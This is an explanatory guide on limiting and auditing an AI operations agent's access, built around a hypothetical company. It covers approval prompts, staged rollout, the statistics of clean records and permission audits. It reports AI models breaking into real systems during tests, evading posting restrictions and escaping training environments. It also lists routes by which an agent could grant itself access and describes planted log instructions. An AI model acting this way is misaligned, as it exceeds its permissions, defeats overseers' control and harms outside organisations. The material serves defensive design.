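The settings also matter a great deal. With the worked example's settings, the company's agent would use 3 × (3 + 3) = 18 units a minute for its two write permissions, because it reads text from outsiders and can change servers. That makes 180 units per alert and 9,000 for the night, before any surcharge. The agent would have at most 3,000 units (600 + 5 × 480) for an eight-hour night, so it would run out after about 16 alerts. If the logs contained customers' details, the ceiling would block every restart. The surcharge also suits this agent poorly, because frequent requests are a warning sign in a coding assistant but normal for an agent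 that handles 50 alerts.

### Risk tokens and access budgets for people

In December 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, published a report on how intelligence agencies share secrets. It said the existing system of classification and clearances "is broken" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2004). JASON wanted agencies to judge the risk of each transaction. For example, showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy (The Washington Times, 2004). JASON proposed a currency of risk tokens. One token would stand for one day's on-screen access to one document by an average person with a Secret clearance, and riskier access would require more tokens.

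*Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to roles. Employees pay a base price for tasks within their own roles and a multiple of it for other tasks. The multiple is infinite where two duties must stay separate, such as requesting and approving the same payment. In the paper's example, a hospital intern has 200 units a week. Opening a record outside the intern's roles costs 35 units instead of the usual 7, so the intern can do it in an emergency but cannot copy the whole database.

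The scheme relied on employees saving their budget, since those who ran out could expect an audit. That threat doesn't deter an agent, so Parkinson and colleagues have the issuer enforce the limit. They also expect prices to be less of a burden for a program than for a busy nurse, because a program can compare the cost of every option without getting tired.

### The 93% approval figure

When a request goes beyond what a rule or budget allows, a person has to decide, and the decision is useful only if that person looks at the request. Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite this figure, but the post doesn't give the number of users, the period or the method.

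The figure shows that users rarely refuse, not that they are careless. If 93 of 100 commands are harmless, a user who reads every command and refuses the seven harmful ones will approve 93%, and so will a user who refuses seven at random. Measuring carelessness requires knowing how often users approve requests they should refuse.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such a test, which Anthropic ran later. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers supervise the agent on coding work and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because nearly all are routine.

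The test is much better evidence of careless approval than the 93% figure, though it probably overstates the problem for the company. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check. In Yan's smaller experiment, people who reviewed every action blocked more than half of the unrequested ones, but they faced only 18 prompts.

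Anthropic's automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to, for example because the user had approved a similar action before. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which make up much of an operations agent's work.

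### Approving actions, plans or irreversible steps

The company can decide which actions its engineer must approve. The table is based on a hypothetical eight-hour night with four actions per alert and ten alerts about full disks, for which the agent proposes deleting files.

| The engineer approves | Requests a night | Average interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 | 2.4 minutes | Most requests are harmless reads, so attention fades |
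| A plan for each repair | 50 | 9.6 minutes | The agent may depart from the plan |
| Only irreversible actions | 10 | 48 minutes | Reversible actions can still cause an outage |

Requiring approval for every action may be less safe than it seems, because people look for ways around it. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

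A plan shows how the steps fit together, which a permission request for a single step cannot. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although a user may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different solution. The company's agent can use its baseline access to read the logs and then propose a plan based on them. The issuer should lease only the permissions needed for the approved steps, because otherwise the agent could get approval for a restart and then delete files.

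The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions these are. They have to include sending data out, which can't be undone even though it changes nothing on a server. The company can reduce the number of actions that need approval by making more of them reversible, as Railway did by delaying deletions. For example, the agent could move temporary files to another disk for two days instead of erasing them.

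The third option suits the company best for routine repairs, because the rules and the gateway already limit restarts. The engineer should also have to approve a plan before the agent changes any server not named in an alert. That might add two or three requests a night, few enough for the engineer to read each one properly.

### What an approver has to see

Suppose that at 02:14 the agent asks to restart the database on server 30. The message to the engineer could contain the following:

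| Field | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Alert 5120, web shop on server 12 not responding since 02:10 | Monitoring system |
| Request | Restart the database on server 30, once, before 02:24 | Issuer |
| Affected | All shop orders, for about one minute | Company's inventory |
| Reversible | No, customers may lose unfinished orders | Company's inventory |
| Already held | Two write permissions on server 12 until 02:21 | Issuer |
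| Read so far | Logs that contain text from visitors | Gateway |
| If no answer | Refused at 02:19 | Policy |

Parkinson and colleagues recommend building the message from facts that the issuer holds rather than from the agent's own explanation, because an injected instruction can control what the agent writes. Anthropic similarly removes the agent's explanations before its automated check runs, so that they cannot lead the check to a bad decision. When Anthropic left in both the explanations and the tool results, the check did worse on the cases where the agent overstepped.

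An engineer will still want to know why the agent identified the database as the cause, so the message can include that reason below the table, marked as the agent's claim. A prompt written by the PocketOS agent would have repeated its wrong guess about the volume, but a lookup could have shown that the volume held live data.

Showing the task next to the access request also helps approvers spot requests that are too broad. In a case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The automated check caught the mismatch, and a person who saw the task and the role together could have caught it too.

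The engineer's approval should cover one action and expire if the agent doesn't use it. The engineer also needs to be able to grant less than the agent asked for, because someone who can only accept or refuse at 02:14 may grant too much access in order to get the shop running.

### Emergency access

Emergency access lets a person exceed the normal limits when waiting would do more harm. Suppose that at 03:30 the database on server 30 is corrupt, and the only repair is to delete its volume and restore a backup. The agent's upper limit doesn't allow this, and the engineer's everyday access may not either if the company has reduced that too.

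The company should decide in advance who may grant temporary extra access. In the example, the on-call engineer requests it and a manager on call approves it. If the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes, the engineer may open a sealed credential without approval, which alerts the manager and the head of security. This credential must work when the issuer is down, since that outage may be the emergency. The access goes only to the engineer, but the agent can report the fault and suggest a repair.

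Even in an emergency, the grant should be as small as the situation allows. Salim and colleagues describe an intern who urgently needs a patient's record and should get permission to read it on screen but not to print it. To repair the corrupt database, the engineer needs permission to delete and restore one volume. Nobody needs permission to delete the logs, and the Five Eyes agencies recommend holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

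The access ends after 30 minutes, and an extension requires a new decision. A sealed credential, however, keeps working until somebody replaces it, so the company has to rotate it after each use. Someone must also remove whatever the engineer added during the repair, such as a user account or an open firewall port.

On the next working day, a person who neither requested nor granted the access reviews what happened. The reviewer compares the commands with the stated reason, checks that the access and anything left behind are gone, and asks whether a normal lease could have covered the repair. An engineer who acted reasonably under pressure should not be punished. Otherwise, they may hesitate too long next time or share a password to avoid the procedure.

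Such reviews are possible only if emergencies are rare. Salim and colleagues cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals, where staff used a mechanism for overriding refusals in 17% of all record accesses. In one month, they used it at least once on 54% of the active records they accessed. About 74% of staff had permission to use it, and there were too many overrides to monitor for misuse. If 17% of the company's alerts required an override, it would have eight or nine emergencies a night, or about 255 a month. Hospitals have a strong reason to accept so many overrides, because refusing access may harm a patient. A company with a broken web shop should take frequent emergencies as a sign that its ordinary leases are too narrow.

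### Why an agent must not approve its own access

A limit on the agent matters most when the model has misread a situation or followed a planted instruction. If the same model can approve exceptions, the same misreading or instruction can lead it to approve one it shouldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. They also say that an agent should delegate access without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

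*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker can forge an approval. The system it describes hides high-risk tools from an agent until the task needs them and a trusted source has authorized their use. For example, the tool for sending email appears only after a separate step confirms the recipient. Planted instructions never led the agent to use a hidden high-risk tool when only trusted steps could record such confirmations, but the defence failed when outside text could record them. The tests used a controlled benchmark, and the system does not prevent misuse of a tool after a genuine approval.

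The company's agent could approve its own access without ever touching the issuer's settings:

- It could open an alert. The rule in step 3 grants a lease for any server that an open alert names, so an agent that can create alerts can give itself write access to any of the 40 servers.
- It could answer for the engineer. If approvals arrive through the chat system and the agent can post there under the engineer's name, it can approve its own request.
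- It could start a sub-agent with wider access and have the sub-agent do the work.
- It could cause an alert by restarting a service that was running normally, and then get a new lease to repair it.

The company closes the first two routes by giving the agent no permission to create alerts and by requiring the engineer's own signature on approvals. For the third, the issuer counts a sub-agent's leases as the agent's own. The fourth is harder to close because restarting services is part of the agent's job, so the issuer limits the number of leases per server and requires the engineer's approval for any beyond that limit.

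Using a second model to review requests poses a weaker form of the same problem. If the reviewer follows fixed rules and doesn't read the text that may have misled the agent, its approval isn't self-approval. But two models can make the same mistake, and Parkinson and colleagues cite research in which attackers subverted models that were monitoring other models. The company can let such a reviewer refuse requests or pass them to the engineer, but leave the power to grant more access with the rules and the people who write them. The agent can give up a lease early without approval.

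## Widening access in stages

The company wants its agent to eventually have read access to all 40 servers and temporary write access during alerts. Granting all of this on the first night would mean testing the agent when its mistakes could affect the web shop's customers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise extending an agent's access in steps and taking it back after failures. They give no figures for when to do either, so the company has to set its own.

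### Five stages and what each requires

The team should define failure before it starts, because people tend to excuse mistakes after they happen. In this example, a failure is any action or proposal that would stop a healthy service, destroy data somebody needs, expose private data or exceed the agent's scope. Each alert counts as one trial, because the four actions in a typical alert depend on one another and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

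| Stage | Credentials | Evidence needed to advance | Event that sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past alerts on copied data | Test credentials that only the copies accept | No failure in 500 alerts that the team kept for the final check | An attempt to reach anything outside the copies ends the test |
| 2. Read-only access to live systems | 15-minute tokens for the 80 read permissions | No failure in 300 alerts (6 nights) | Private data in the agent's output: to stage 1 |
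| 3. Proposed actions, carried out by people | The same, plus posting to internal tickets | No harmful proposal in 700 alerts (14 nights) | A harmful proposal: to stage 1 |
| 4. Approved actions, carried out by the agent | A lease for each action the engineer approves | No failure in 3,000 alerts (60 nights) | A command that differs from the approved one: to stage 3. A harmful proposal: to stage 1 |
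| 5. Unapproved action on 4 servers, then on all 40 | Automatic leases from a pool of 8 write permissions, later 80 | No failure in 300 alerts on the 4 servers (60 nights) | An outage caused by the agent: to stage 4. Lost data: to stage 1 |

In stage 1, the team adjusts the agent's instructions using 1,000 of last month's 1,500 alerts. The team keeps the other 500 for the final check, because an agent will probably do well on alerts used to tune it. The team can also plant hostile instructions in the copied logs, which would be reckless on live servers.

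In stage 2, the agent writes its diagnosis to a file that the engineer opens only after finishing the repair. If the engineer read it first, they might follow a wrong diagnosis and then record that the agent had agreed with them.

In stage 3, the engineer sees the agent's proposals for the first time and types the commands using their own login. They note whether they used each proposal unchanged, altered it or rejected it. The agent still can't change a server directly, but a tired engineer may carry out a harmful proposal.

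In stage 4, a harmful proposal counts as a failure even if the engineer refuses it, because nobody will be there to refuse it in stage 5. To measure how many bad requests the engineer catches, the team also occasionally sends a fake request for a harmful action, which the gateway will block even if the engineer approves it.

For stage 5, the company picks four servers it could do without for an hour and leaves out server 12, which runs the web shop. The agent still needs the engineer's approval for irreversible actions and for repairs on servers not named in an alert.

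The agent's owner should decide when to widen its access, but reductions should be automatic. If the agent requests the deletion of a volume at 04:00, the gateway refuses and the issuer stops granting leases, without waiting for a person to respond. The agencies recommend such automatic restrictions when an agent behaves unexpectedly. They also want organisations to prioritise reviewing cases in which a safeguard blocked an action or a person refused one.

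### Separating the test from live systems

Stage 1 is safe only if the copies have their own network, credentials and data. The copied settings of server 12 still contain the address of the live database on server 30. If the network allows the connection and the database accepts the agent's credential, an agent repairing the copy can restart the real database. Blocking the connection or rejecting the credential would prevent this, but the company needs both safeguards in case one fails. At PocketOS, an agent working in staging deleted a production volume because it had access to a token for live systems. Real passwords left in the copied data would also undo the separation.

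Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a network barrier failed. Models had to break into fictional computers in an environment run by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems, belonging to three organisations. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found them in July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

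In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. That brought the total to seven runs. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also corrected its July explanation that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. It now thinks that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to risk harm to complete the task. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of that test. The invented company therefore can't rely on its agent to notice that it has left the test and stop.

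Unlike in the company's replays, the models' task in these tests was to attack something, and they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but this is its assessment of its own models. METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate. The open network connection, however, is a mistake any company could make.

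Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Under the company's new rules, test environments have no internet access by default, their isolation must be checked before every evaluation, and API keys must be stored outside them. A monitor must alert a person and end any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

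The invented company can adopt most of this cheaply. Before each replay, a script on the copies tries to reach a live server, the internet and the issuer of live credentials, and the replay starts only if every attempt fails. Two further recommendations concern the task itself:

- The instructions should forbid contact with outside systems, not merely state that such contact is impossible. If the statement turns out to be false, the agent has no rule to follow.
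- The team should check that each task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other ways. Some old alerts required permissions the agent doesn't have. For these, the team should make clear that reporting the problem to the engineer is a correct result.

### What 300 or 3,000 clean alerts prove

Suppose that every alert has the same probability *p* of ending in a failure, and that the alerts are independent. The probability of *n* alerts without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% probability:

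(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

At 50 alerts a night, the company has 18,250 alerts a year.

| Clean alerts | Nights | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 1% | About 180 |
| 3,000 | 60 | 0.1% | About 18 |
| 30,000 | 600 | 0.01% | About 2 |

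The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a week without failures is weak evidence of a low rate. An agent that fails on one alert in 1,000 has a 74% chance of handling 300 alerts without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰).

The bound also depends on reviewers noticing failures. If they catch only a share *d* of them, it becomes 3/(*d* × *n*). If they catch half, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.2% after 3,000 alerts with no failures noticed. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands it showed them. If the company's engineer did no better in stage 4, the bound would be about 0.74%, or more than 130 failures a year. The team can estimate *d* from the fake requests.

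After one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so one failure in 3,000 alerts raises it only from 0.1% to 0.16%. That increase alone would hardly justify returning the agent to an earlier stage, but the team needs to know whether the same fault could have destroyed data. If the team fixes the fault by changing the agent, it has to start a new count.

Limiting stage 5 to four servers reduces the possible damage but means the company gathers evidence more slowly. If alerts are spread evenly, the four servers produce only five a night, so collecting 300 alerts takes 60 nights. A failure rate of 1% would mean about 18 failures a year on those servers, and about 180 if the company extended the agent's access to all 40. In deciding whether to extend it, the company therefore has to rely mostly on the 3,000 proposals from stage 4, and to assume that the agent acts the same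 way when nobody checks its work.

### Emergencies, attackers and behaviour under test

Even a bound of 0.1% covers only alerts like those in the sample. An emergency that happens once a month will occur about twice in 60 nights. If the agent handles both correctly, the sample is too small for the approximation 3/*n*. The exact formula gives a bound of 78% on the failure rate, so the agent could still fail in most such emergencies.

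Alerts are also not fully independent. If a power failure sets off 50 alerts, an agent that handles the first one correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too, so those alerts are closer to one trial than to 50. Failures cluster too. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first search came from the same exercise and hit the same organisation.

Attackers weaken the bound further because they choose what the agent reads. Sixty nights without an attack don't test how the agent responds to one. Someone who finds a log line that misleads the agent can reuse it every night, and the failure rate for those alerts may be close to 100%. The team should plant its own hostile log lines and count the results separately, but this tests only the attacks the team thought of.

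The third difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. The agencies warn of this and recommend varying the test conditions, including the timing and whether other agents are present. Anthropic encountered the problem when it simulated the incident whose misbehaviour concerned it most, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, or they might dismiss the evidence that a system is real, as Mythos 5 had done. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply outside the simulation.

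The usual pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The hypothetical company should therefore not add its 500 replayed alerts to the 3,000 live ones to get a lower bound. It should also restart the count at each stage, because an agent that knows an engineer will check its proposal may decide differently when nobody will.

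### Changes that restart the count

A clean record belongs to one combination of model, tools, data and permissions. When the company changes any of these, the agent returns to stage 1:

- A new model may make different decisions in the same situation. In July 2026, during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic reran the test from one particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.
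- A new tool gives the agent new ways to complete old tasks. An agent that has always restarted the shop through the management service may start using a terminal once it has one.
- A new data source can bring in text from outsiders or private data. If the agent begins to read customers' emails, anyone who can send an email can try to instruct it.
- A new permission can complete a dangerous combination, such as reading logs and posting in public.

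The list should also include changes to the standing instructions, since the agencies note that small differences in wording can affect evaluation results. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name, so the company should specify the exact version wherever the supplier allows.

When the count restarts, the replays in stage 1 might take only a day, but the 3,000 live alerts of stage 4 take another 60 nights. If the supplier releases a new model every two months and the company adopts each one, the agent will never reach stage 5. The company can keep the old version running while the new one goes through the early stages beside it. This also lets the team return to the old version if the new one fails. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the new one is ready, the new version should continue from the stage it has reached, even if the engineer then has to approve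 repairs again.

### OpenAI's pause and restored access

OpenAI stepped back in this way with one of its own agents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that can work on a task for hours or days without supervision. OpenAI gave it limited, monitored use inside the company and saw behaviour that earlier tests had not captured. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only in the company's chat system, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work, so stepping back could not undo the disclosure.

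OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews a whole series of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It restored only limited access, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

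The replays are modest evidence because there were few of them, the model did not necessarily attempt the same action again, and OpenAI was judging its own safeguards. The day after the post appeared, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It happened during a test that deliberately ran without the usual safeguards, according to a July statement by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), so it doesn't prove that the restored access was unsafe. But success in one setting had not made the company's other uses of its models safe.

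In August, OpenAI also kept a significant number of training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security requirements, rather than until a set date. In September, it paused the training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape the restricted environments, and they found several ways out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement, in which training and testing take place offline.

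In a separate review earlier in the year, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes. At the invented company, someone other than the person who fixed a fault should test the fix before the agent advances again.

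### The cost of going slowly

In the example, stages 2 to 5 take at least 140 nights, and 7,000 alerts arrive in that time. An obvious objection to waiting that long is that people make mistakes too. If the on-call engineer, often woken from sleep, caused harm in 0.5% of repairs, that would be 35 harmful mistakes over the 140 nights, while an agent with a failure rate of 0.1% would make seven.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature. This advice treats delay mainly as lost efficiency, but delay can also reduce safety if people do the work worse than agents would. In its July statement, the Directorate expects agents to become a powerful help to cyber defenders and encourages organisations to keep adopting AI, though still in steps.

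The objection is weaker than it appears from the figures, because the company doesn't know at the start that its agent fails only 0.1% of the time. After six clean nights the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 70 failures in 7,000 alerts. The engineer's mistakes are also likely to affect one server at a time, whereas an agent with access to all 40 can repeat a mistake on all of them before anyone notices. The engineer also doesn't work alone for all 140 nights. The agent gives no help in stage 2, which lasts six nights, but it provides a diagnosis from stage 3 on and carries out the repairs in stage 4.

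The objection does apply to waiting times that nobody has justified. During stages 2 and 3, the company can record how often the engineer makes harmful mistakes, using the same definition of failure as for the agent, and compare the agent with that rate. If the engineer's rate is 0.5%, the upper bound on the agent's rate falls to that level after 600 alerts without a harmful mistake, so stage 4 could end after 12 nights instead of 60. Twenty nights would give only a rough estimate of the engineer's rate, and the comparison is fair only for tasks in which the agent's worst mistake is no worse than a person's.

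The company can also let some tasks advance faster than others. Restarting a stopped service could move to stage 5 while clearing files stays in stage 4, because a needless restart wastes a minute and a deleted file may be gone for good. Each kind of task then needs its own count of clean alerts. If 30 of the 50 nightly alerts concern stopped services, reaching 600 clean ones takes 20 nights. For a kind of alert that comes up once a week, it would take more than 11 years, so the engineer should keep approving those repairs.

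## Auditing what the agent can do and has done

Suppose the company's agent has worked on all 40 servers for 90 days. It always holds 80 of its 160 approved permissions, which let it read metrics and logs, and it can lease the other 80 to restart services and clear temporary files. In that time, people at the company have connected new tools, changed roles and copied scripts, and any of these changes may have given the agent access that nobody approved. An audit has to find out what the agent can do now and what it has done since the last audit.

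### The audit in six steps

1. Find every agent and its owner. The team compares the inventory with the agents that are really running, using the issuer's list of identities, the bills from model suppliers and the network connections to those suppliers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend repeating this comparison periodically and refusing access to any agent or key that is missing from the register. In the example, the inventory lists the operations agent, its log-searching helper and a deployment agent, but a fourth agent is running too. A developer set it up to summarise tickets and has since left the company.

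2. List the credentials of each agent, including those its tools and helpers hold. The list gives each credential's expiry date and last use, and notes whether its holder can create more credentials.

3. Compute the agent's effective authority by following every route from those credentials to an operation on a resource.

4. Compare the effective authority with the approved scope, and the approved scope with the agent's actual use. The comparison with the scope finds access that nobody approved, and the comparison with use finds approved access that may be unnecessary.

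5. Test that forbidden actions fail. For the company, these are the 240 permissions outside the scope, and a script can try each one on a dummy volume, file or account. Some attempts may fail for an unrelated reason, such as a misspelled volume name. The script should therefore repeat each kind of command with an administrator's credential, to confirm that it would have worked with the right permission.

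6. Remove or justify the excess. Every exception needs a reason, the name of the person who accepts it, and a date on which it ends unless somebody renews it.

The agent's owner should not run the audit alone, because the owner approved much of the access under review. The agencies advise regular reviews by third parties. A model can help sort the records, but the agent under audit should not help decide what counts as excessive access.

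### Tracing authority through roles, tools, secrets and other agents

A list of the agent's direct permissions would show the 160 permissions and the right to post in the internal ticket system. To find the rest, the team asks four questions about the agent's account:

| Route | Question |
|---|---|
| Roles | Which roles and groups does the account belong to, and which larger groups contain those? |
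| Tool servers | What could each tool server do with its own credentials? |
| Readable secrets | Which keys could the agent find in files, settings or logs? |
| Sub-agents and other agents | Which agents receive authority from this one, or act on what it writes? |

Each answer can lead to another account with its own roles, tools and secrets, so the team repeats the questions for each new account until it finds nothing new.

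In the example, this search finds a path to the configuration of every server:

1. The agent posts its repair suggestions through an MCP server for the ticket system. The MCP server's "update ticket" function lets the caller change any field of a ticket, including its approval status.
2. The MCP server logs in with its own account, which has the role "support staff".
3. Last year an administrator added that role to the group "change managers", so that support staff could close change requests at weekends. Members of the group can also approve change requests.
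4. The deployment agent carries out every approved change request, and it has permission to edit configuration on all 40 servers.

The operations agent can write a change request, mark it as approved and have the deployment agent edit any server's configuration. Its effective authority covers at least 200 of the 400 permissions, although its scope lists only 160. An attacker could trigger this sequence by planting a line in a log.

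The earlier checks would miss this path. A search for forgotten keys finds nothing because no key is transferred. The test in step 5 also passes, because the operations agent can't edit configuration directly. The team has to test the path itself by having the operations agent's account approve a harmless change to a copied server, then checking whether the deployment agent makes the change. To close the path, the team gives the MCP server an account that can only add comments and has the deployment agent check for a manager's signature instead of relying on the status field.

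A record of delegation would not have shown the connection either, because the operations agent never passed authority to the deployment agent. It only wrote text that the deployment agent acted on. The audit therefore also needs a separate record of where content comes from, as Surapani and colleagues recommend. They add that delegation need not form a simple chain, since authority can branch among several agents and merge again.

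This search is still necessary when limits are automatic. Parkinson and colleagues' guarantees for their elastic scheme don't cover credentials or channels missing from the declared deployment. They also treat tool servers as potentially hostile, because a tool server can use the full scope of any credentials it holds, however little the agent requests.

### Ninety-six of 160 permissions used

Over the 90 days, the agent handled 4,500 alerts and used 96 of its 160 approved permissions. It never used the other 64 (40%).

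| Operation | Approved | Used | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read metrics | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Read logs | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Restart services | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Clear temporary files | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 96 | 64 |

The quickest response would be to remove all 64. Before doing that, the team looks at why the agent didn't use them:

| Unused permissions | Number | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
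| All four operations on 4 standby servers | 16 | These servers take over only when a main server fails | Keep |
| Reading logs, restarting and clearing files on 4 payroll servers | 12 | Engineers make every repair there, and the logs name employees | Remove |
| Restarting services on 14 other servers | 14 | No service there crashed in the 90 days, but some did last year | Keep |
| Clearing files on 18 servers | 18 | A nightly job already empties the temporary directories | Remove |
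| Clearing files on 4 accounting servers | 4 | The disks fill up once a year, when the annual accounts run | Keep |

The team removed 30 permissions and kept 34. If it had removed all 64, the agent could not have accessed the standby database on the night the main one failed.

Ninety days is too short a period to show which rare faults the agent must handle. If a fault occurs at random, on average once a year, the probability that it doesn't occur in 90 days is

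e^(−90/365) ≈ 0.78.

If a fault occurs once a year on average, the chance that a 90-day log contains no trace of it is about four in five. With a full year of records the chance is 37%, and the company would need about three years of records to reduce it to 5%. For a fault that occurs once a month on average, 90 days of records leave roughly the same 5% chance. The case for keeping a rarely used permission has to come from other evidence, such as older incident reports, a practice switch to the standby servers, or replays on copies with the permission removed.

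The risk from an unused permission also depends on whether the agent always has it or has it only during a lease. The 14 restart permissions are leased, so they add little risk while no alert is open. The agent can read logs at any time, so removing its access to logs on the payroll servers reduces its everyday access, while most of the other removals only reduce what it could lease.

The agent may also have used a permission it should not hold. The records show that it cleared temporary files on servers 21 and 22 every few nights, and each time the sales reports failed the next morning because the reporting program was still using those files. The team removes these two permissions, even though a review based on use would rate them among the most necessary, and has an engineer deal with the disks.

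The new scope has 128 permissions, 94 that the agent used and 34 that it didn't. A rule that kept only used permissions would have removed those 34, which the agent needs, and kept two others that did harm.

The scope can also be too narrow, and the best sign of this is refused requests. If the agent asked for the same configuration change on 30 nights and the engineer made it by hand each time, the team should consider adding that permission to the agent's scope. In Parkinson and colleagues' scheme, persistent legitimate demand is similarly a reason for the owner to reconsider the agent's permanent access, but the owner decides whether to change it.

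### Excess access in clouds and GitHub workflows

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures that suggest how much excess access audits might find: cloud identities use 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows are over-privileged. Workflows are automated procedures, such as testing a program whenever somebody changes its code. Neither figure covers AI agents.

The figures also measure different things. The 1% measures use, but some unused permissions are necessary, as the company found with its own 40%. The 99.8% is the share of workflows with more access than they need, but it doesn't measure how much more, since a workflow with one spare permission counts the same as one with fifty.

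Excess authority may be a bigger problem for agents than for workflows, because nobody can read an agent's steps in advance as they can a workflow's. However, an organisation might also watch a new agent more closely than an old script. According to Parkinson and colleagues, excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it, so nothing breaks or draws attention to it. This explanation should apply to both agents and workflows. An agent may be the first to use that authority if it follows a planted instruction.

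### A record of one action

The comparison with use works only if the records identify each action precisely. The company already logs the time, sender, requester, operation, server, sequence number and result of each command. For an audit, it adds the task, the credential, the arguments, the policy decision and the approver. If the engineer approved the restart of the database on server 30 during the 02:10 alert, the record would look like this:

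| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 02:15:08, number 4191 |
| User | None, started by the monitoring system |
| Agent | ops-agent, with the exact model version |
| Task | Alert 5120, web shop on server 12 not responding |
| Credential | Lease 731, expires at 02:24 |
| Operation and resource | Restart a service on server 30 |
| Arguments | Order database, one restart |
| Policy decision | Allowed with approval, policy version 14 |
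| Approver | On-call engineer, signed at 02:15:01 |
| Result | Database running again at 02:15:52 |

The log's credential field contains the lease's number instead of the token, so that a leaked log doesn't expose the token. The log entry for a sub-agent's request would also need to name everyone who passed the authority along. Surapani and colleagues want an investigator to be able to trace each consequential action to a person, check that it stayed within what that person delegated, and give the person a way to contest it. They find that few documented systems reliably allow all three.

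The gateway records the request and its decision before it forwards the command, then adds the result afterwards. If the gateway crashes in between, the log still contains a command without a result, so the team knows to check server 30. The gateway also records refused requests, since an attempt to delete a volume is important even if it fails.

An auditor can miss an attack even when the log names the correct agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's authority. The log entries look legitimate because a trusted agent made the changes. The task field lets the auditor ask why an agent working on one supplier's order changed another supplier's contract.

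### Protecting the log from the agent and from intruders

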